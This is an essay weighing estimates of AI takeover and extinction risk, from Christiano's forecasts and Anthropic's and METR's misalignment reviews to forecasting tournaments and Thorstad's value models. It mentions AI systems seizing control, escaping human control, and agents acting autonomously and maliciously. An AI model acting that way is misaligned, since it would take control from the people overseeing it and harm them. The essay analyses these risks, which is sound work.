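Some of the most prominent warnings now concern the next few years. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began with the point he considered most important, that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be about as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, also spoke. He warned that superintelligence was closer than people had expected, according to Field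 (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

Christiano gave numbers a week later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speaking as a private citizen. He says in the transcript, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk of a takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless they slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to a takeover more than 30 per cent of the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano had changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

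In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction from AI within a decade. This is not directly comparable with Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover, which humans could survive. Even one person's estimates can vary widely depending on the outcome. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, but the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent. People often quote estimates for these different outcomes together as "p(doom)".

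### Low risk now, high risk within ten years

Hubinger also thinks that current models pose little risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones. His employer, Anthropic, gives similarly low ratings in its official assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would help cause a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to mid-July of that year, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though the company thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

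In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that section as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

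A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited. Suppose, for illustration, that the models in use this year carry a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, and that the risk grows by half each year as developers replace them with more capable ones. The risk in the tenth year is still below 4 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the decade is about 11 per cent. If the annual risk stayed at one in 1,000, that chance would be only 1 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the risk from today's models but differ more than tenfold about the risk over the decade, because they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether safety work will keep pace.

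Christiano's figure of 10 per cent for a single year leaves much less time for the risk to go from low to high, so the speed of development matters a great deal. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more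 powerful systems would try to escape human control. This uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that the risk is low, but also hard to defend 10 per cent rather than 1 or 30.

### What a high probability leaves open

Even if the highest of these estimates is correct, people may not know how to reduce the risk. A programme that removes a tenth of a 1 per cent risk has a one in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, while one that removes a millionth of a 50 per cent risk has a one in two million chance, even though the second risk is fifty times greater. Carlsmith ended his discussion of the probabilities by saying that what people should do about the risk is "a further question".

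Christiano proposes that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he expects securing them to take months, possibly six to twelve. Without that protection, a rival could steal the companies' work and race ahead if they later slowed down for safety. How much the proposal would lower his 10 per cent estimate depends on whether the companies would agree, whether the better security would hold, and whether they would use the extra time to make AI safer. Christiano admits that few people share his view, and according to Patel he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence.

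Yudkowsky defends individual effort by arguing that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a small chance of making the difference. He says this is not Pascal's wager unless the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability. His own estimate leaves up to a 5 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is not tiny. But the reasons people give for very high estimates of the risk, such as the difficulty of controlling AI and the pressure to compete, are also reasons to expect that efforts to prevent the disaster will fail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at between 99.9 and 99.999999 per cent. At the upper end, humanity has a one in 100 million chance of escape. A person who works on AI safety at those odds is again relying on a minute probability of an enormous gain, unless some action, such as never building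 superintelligence, would drastically change the odds if people took it.

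## The objection that the probabilities lack evidence

When Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10 per cent, several writers objected to his giving a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will still take it for an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the figure sounds scientific and so gives authority to a wild claim. Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 per cent himself, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling" (reported in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

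The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made the case in more detail two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has justified any particular figure for extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it. They do not think it meaningless to put a probability on a unique event, and they do not object to people doing so in academic work or private decisions.

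### Frequencies, models and track records

They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: pointing to how often similar things have happened, deriving the probability from a model they both trust, or showing a record of good predictions.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor reckon that this choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even events that look unique belong to some reference class. Greece had never left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still treat its exit as an example of a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

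For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. *Forecasting AI Overview* starts from data on historical catastrophes and extinctions. The choice of class largely decides the answer. Steam power and electricity never came close to ending humanity, so a forecaster who groups AI with them will start from a low probability. The starting probability will be high if the forecaster instead compares superintelligent AI to the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, after which every other human species disappeared. To choose between these comparisons, a forecaster would need to know whether people can build superintelligent AI and keep control of it, which is most of what the forecast was meant to estimate.

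A good model can give a probability without data on past cases. A card player can work out that the chance of drawing an ace from a full pack is one in 13 without a record of earlier draws. Some forecasters take a similar approach to estimating when AI will match human ability. They assume that it will take about as much computation as a human brain performs, and then assume a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions tenuous, and point out that none of them bears on whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith's argument also resembles a model, since he multiplies the probabilities of six premises, but he chose each probability by judgement, so the product is no more reliable than his guesses.

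The remaining possible support for the probabilities is the forecasters' track record. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced, with no evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as far from anything that forecasters have shown they can predict.

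Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they repeated the argument and added that the other inputs to a cost-benefit calculation are as uncertain as the probabilities, since a policy meant to reduce the risk might increase it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is mostly about misuse of AI, they still ask for stronger justification when a government restricts something because of harms that are only anticipated. *At a glance*, their guide to their own writing, lists the 2024 essay among the foundational ones.

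### Why asteroids are different

Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid might destroy a civilisation, although nobody has seen one do so. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to calculate how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and they extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. In a made-up example, if impacts with ten times the energy were always ten times rarer, and one of a certain size happened every century, then one with 10,000 times as much energy would happen about once in a million years. Scientists then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide.

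The estimate works because small and large asteroids obey the same physical laws. But Greaves and MacAskill had to guess how likely a global catastrophe would be to cause extinction. The asteroid figure is therefore a measured frequency multiplied by a guess, whereas every factor in the AI figure is a guess.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock that tries to do for AI what astronomers do with small impacts. AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

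Small losses from AI are a doubtful guide to large ones. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend line through them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones that people worry about. A seizure of power by a superintelligent system would be a different kind of event from today's accidents, so the accidents could stay rare and minor until it happened.

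Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of catastrophically misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that it may really be zero and that more research could show whether it is. They illustrate the term with another asteroid, YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from their measurements, and further measurements resolved it. But 2 per cent was a good estimate even while the risk was speculative, because astronomers understood both the orbit and the errors in their instruments. The AI figures aren't based on anything like orbital mechanics, and that is a better reason to distrust them than the fact that the risk is speculative.

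### The forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-run attempt to forecast existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

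The participants answered 172 questions, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward the best forecast for 2100, so the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. These are the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
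|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Comparing opposite quartiles makes the gap look about as wide as it can. The medians differ by a factor of eight, which is still large for people who had spent months on the subject.

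According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. They report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events could soon have proved them wrong. This pattern fits the second explanation, but it would also appear if people sincerely thought, as Hubinger does, that AI is safe now and will be dangerous later. Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and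 another had wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls.

Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that their answers reflected a general sense of how dangerous the world is as well as facts about each danger. Even the ranking of the dangers is disputed. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.074 per cent, about seven times their figure for engineered pathogens. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at about a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics.

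### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the forecasts with those answers and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table, drawn from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

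| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current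 trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so people who think extinction likely have about the same record as people who think it unlikely. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who did use the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', arguing that trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. The later results weaken that advice, since the superforecasters were no more accurate overall and were less accurate on AI.

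The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress may also mean that their extinction figure was too low. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median for 2030 was 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid, and the organisers describe the overall effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by five would give about 2 per cent, which is probably too high because their original figure already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. Fast progress also brings the danger nearer, but it doesn't show whether people will be able to control the systems.

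More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record of past forecasts, however long, could not reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same, except that G reports 1 per cent for anything less likely than that, such as an event with a one in 5,000 chance.

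Two standard rules for scoring forecasts are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

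But these numbers assume that F and G answer different questions. In that case most of the difference between their scores is luck, because one of them may get harder questions or more surprising results. In a tournament everybody can answer the same questions. F and G would then give the same answers and get the same scores on 99 questions in 100, so most of the luck cancels out.

Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01, and use natural logarithms. With the log score, the calculation goes as follows:

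- F's average advantage is ε²/4 per question, or 0.000025, whether or not the questions are the same.
- If F and G answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4 per question.
- For a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)², or 10.8/ε², which is about 108,000.

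With the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so F needs 8.1/ε² questions, or about 81,000. Only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1 per cent, and the others contribute nothing to the advantage. If every question had a probability that low, the numbers of questions needed would fall by a factor of 100.

| Scoring rule | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probability under 1% |
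|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 10⁸ | about 10⁵ | about 1,000 |
| Brier score | 10¹² | about 10⁵ | about 1,000 |

The last column makes intuitive sense. Out of 1,000 such events, about five will happen, while G's forecasts imply that ten will. (The formula treats the scores as normally distributed, which is rough when so few events occur, and an exact count gives somewhat higher numbers.)

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1 per cent estimates were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 per cent.

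A test of a thousand questions is feasible, but passing it would not make anyone's extinction forecast trustworthy. The tournament had 172 questions, most of which have not resolved, and many questions about AI depend on one another, since a single breakthrough could settle dozens at once. More importantly, the test would have to use events that do get answers, such as coups or volcanic eruptions, and someone could judge those well and still be wrong about AI. Scores on extinction questions would not help either, because as long as anyone is alive to keep score, every such question that has come due will have resolved as "no". A forecaster who said zero will therefore always have the best score, even if the true risk was 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about extinction holds without their large numbers, because it depends on the lack of comparable events.

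### Reasons the estimates may be too high

Much of the suspicion of bias concerns who makes the forecasts. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that may reasonably think AI could change it for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also think worry about existential risk attracts people to forecasting.

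The tournament's figures give this some support. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a prominent concern. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

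The format of the question may matter even more. When the organisers surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, than if it asked for a percentage. An institute employee said the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the experts' figures by a factor of thousands. Surveys often ask AI researchers for percentages, so it would be worth asking some of them for odds instead.

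Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the log score biases forecasts upwards, though this argument is weaker than it looks. They argue that an uncertain forecaster should choose a number near the top of the range, because the score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. But the score rewards reporting the average, as they acknowledge in a note. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million should therefore say about 0.5 per cent. This is correct, because if half of such events have a 1 per cent chance and the rest have almost none, about one in 200 will happen.

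Biases may also lead forecasters to underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this possibility, but they find the reasons for it less persuasive and do not discuss them, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions on AI. That is a political view and has no bearing on whether the estimates are too low. One reader commenting on the tournament results noted that several forecasters and groups with outstanding recent records, including the forecasting team Samotsvety, gave higher figures for AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that its members might share a community's views.

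### Whether ignorance supports a low number

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested that if nobody can justify a figure of 10 per cent, the same is true of 0.01 per cent. The reader added that this uncertainty also makes it hard to claim, as the essay does, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a low probability of their own. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own threshold at around 0.015 per cent. They tell the story to show how little such numbers convey. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her idea of optimism was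 from theirs.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar defence in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to the essay. Hickman argues that probabilities are useful for policy even when the events are rare or unique. They let people keep track of who has been right about AI progress, and they can be used alongside scenario planning and predictions in words. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI progress is worthwhile. But the tournament so far gives Hickman's argument little support on extinction, because participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their long-run views.

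In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates went further and accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian can hold a credence without a reference class and update it as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that other people have no reason to adopt a forecaster's credence unless the forecaster can show what it is based on.

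Sceptics and defenders start from different assumptions about what to believe in the absence of evidence. Sceptics see AI extinction as a detailed story about the future, like the alien landing, and think such stories deserve a very low probability without strong evidence. Defenders reply that nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth, whereas several companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, so anyone who says this is safe needs an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor offer such an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that a robot that stole paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned, and that no organisation would trust a system with important decisions before it had behaved well in less important ones.

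Evidence can bear on such an argument even if it cannot supply a percentage. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, which suggests that testing does not catch everything. It also reported general agreement among experts that current chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Neither report is enough to determine whether the risk of extinction is 1 or 10 per cent, but more such incidents, or a long period without any, should change what a reasonable person believes.

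Another reader of the 2024 essay raised a problem that better evidence alone would not solve. To decide whether to reduce a risk, people need to know how large it would be if they did nothing. This baseline is easy to define for asteroids, whose paths stay the same if everyone ignores them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of business, to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. There is therefore no clear line between developing AI and making it safe. A forecaster who says 3 per cent may be assuming a great deal of safety work or very little, and two forecasters who give the same number may disagree about what further effort would achieve.

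How much the lack of evidence matters depends on which argument the probability is used in. If a donor counts only people now alive and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about what $1 billion can achieve, saving a life through AI safety costs about $420 at the AI experts' median of 3 per cent, $3,300 at the superforecasters' median and $5,000 at the AI experts' lower quartile. Saving a life with bednets costs $4,000. Some of the tournament's estimates therefore favour AI safety and others favour bednets, and the donor has no reliable way to tell which are right. A donor who also counts 100 trillion future people would choose AI safety at any of these estimates, and even at a risk a thousand times lower than the superforecasters' median.

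## The objection that the stakes are overstated

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks donors who count 100 trillion future people count far too many. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he grants, for the sake of argument, most of what defenders believe: that future lives matter as much as present ones, that people should maximise expected value, and that the risk of extinction this century is about 20 per cent. He then argues that if humanity faces a risk that high in every century, it probably has a short future, so saving humanity now achieves much less than defenders suppose.

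### A future with constant risk

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future, including this century, is then

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

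Suppose a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

A programme that removes 1 per cent of this century's risk is worth 0.01*v*, or one year of human existence, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. When the risk is higher, the programme is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it would save is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

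Cutting a risk from 20 to 10 per cent may be harder than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of the same absolute size. This comparison further weakens the case for people who think the risk is high. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century and 0.5*v* if it is 2 per cent. Only the risk in later centuries has this effect, because it determines how much future a cut now would save. The claim that humanity will always be in great danger therefore weakens the case for reducing the danger now.

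Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow over time. In the table, a programme removes 10 per cent of this century's risk. Value would grow roughly cubically if people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed.

| Value of the *n*th century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*v*) | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth (*nv*) | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
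| Quadratic growth (*n*²*v*) | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth (*n*³*v*) | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes every figure larger, but it also increases the loss from a high lasting risk. Lowering the risk in all future centuries would not help much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth just over half a century.

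Many future lives are still at stake in Thorstad's model. If ten billion people live in each century, *v*/*r* at a 20 per cent risk is 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion spent on AI safety buys a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, which would save 500,000 lives on average, at $2,000 each. That is half the price of saving a life with bednets. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the price was $1, so the model reduces AI safety's advantage over bednets from 4,000 times to two. An advantage that small could easily disappear if the one in 100,000 estimate is too optimistic. Thorstad still says that people should take existential threats seriously, in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

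### Three disputed assumptions

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates, including Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That claim concerns the total risk over a billion years, but people alive today can affect only the risk in their own century and perhaps a few that follow. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century, which is around 100,000 times lower than the figure many defenders give for this century. A tiny cut in the total risk can therefore require an enormous cut in every century's risk, and a generation that fails to keep its own risk low can cancel the progress made by many others.

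Commenting on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord replied that no single programme has to bring about such a low risk. Bostrom's reasoning requires only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk falls that far for other reasons. Ord thinks this is plausible because the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. But one in a million is too low to support Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, because it reduces the expected number to ten billion, little more than the present population. Ord's defence requires either a higher probability, which he says he would give, or many more future lives.

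Thorstad also objects to valuing the removal of one danger as if there were no others. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would remove 1 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

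The third assumption behind Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ lives is that there will be ten billion people per century for a million years, but fertility is falling in most of the world. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Some groups have more children and might reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that their fertility is falling too and that children often don't adopt their parents' views on family size. At Greaves and MacAskill's odds, AI safety matches bednets when about 25 billion lives are at stake, so this projection removes nearly all of AI safety's advantage but does not make it a poor investment.

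A future in space would be larger, but Thorstad argues that its size depends on how quickly people settle new planets. He uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent per century.

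Ord objects to calling any of these assumptions mistakes. He agrees that reducing the risk in one century is less valuable if the risk stays high in later ones, and points out that he wrote the same in *The Precipice*. But he thinks assuming that the risk will stay high is more contentious than assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species. A one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone give an expected future of more than a million years. Another reader asked Ord why he found the assumption of lasting high risk more contentious, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement.

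### The time of perils

Many defenders believe the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. This is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. He thought technological civilisations either destroy themselves early or learn to limit what they do with their knowledge.

The hypothesis makes an enormous difference. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century, and a programme removes 1 per cent of it. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever, the gain is 0.01*v*. If it falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 10,000*v*. The programme raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is

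0.002 × 10,000*v* = 20*v*

or 2,000 times as much.

A person who gives the hypothesis a credence of 1 per cent should therefore expect a gain of about 0.2*v* from that possibility, which is 20 times the gain from all the others together. A credence of one in a million adds a negligible 0.00002*v*. The two gains are equal at a credence of about one in 2,000. With Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion, saving a life costs $1 if the hypothesis is certain, about $95 at a credence of 1 per cent and about $2,000 at one in a million.

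These figures assume that the danger ends with this century. The next table shows how the gain changes if it lasts longer.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2*v* | 0.09*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2*v* | 0.8*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
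| 1 in 10,000 | 20*v* | 8.2*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.01*v* |

*High Risk, Low Reward* compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on safety, but the second is almost certain to die whatever happens and would do better to enjoy the time that remains. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, its chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000.

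Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to pass soon, and finds none of them conclusive:

- Humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that it will grow more patient and more united, for example. But China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would make safety less than seven times more important to whoever governs them. A fall from 20 per cent to one in 10,000 is a 2,000-fold reduction.
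- Humanity may become richer. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and spend more on safety, so risk rises and then falls. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But he objects that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.
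- Humanity may settle other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would be little protection against a superintelligent AI or an engineered pathogen that spaceships could carry. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but building them would take millennia.

In a note, Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the danger by giving a single entity control of civilisation and the ability to manage every other risk, because the question is too difficult for one paper. This is a large omission, because many defenders who worry about AI also expect it to make humanity safe if it goes well. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), concludes more narrowly that the arguments not based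 on AI are too weak.

Another Forum essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that some risks do not recur. Nuclear war could happen in any century for as long as the weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligent AI may instead be a one-time risk that does not return if humanity survives it. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case it was never a danger. In either case, treating AI as a 10 per cent risk in every century would greatly exaggerate the total risk.

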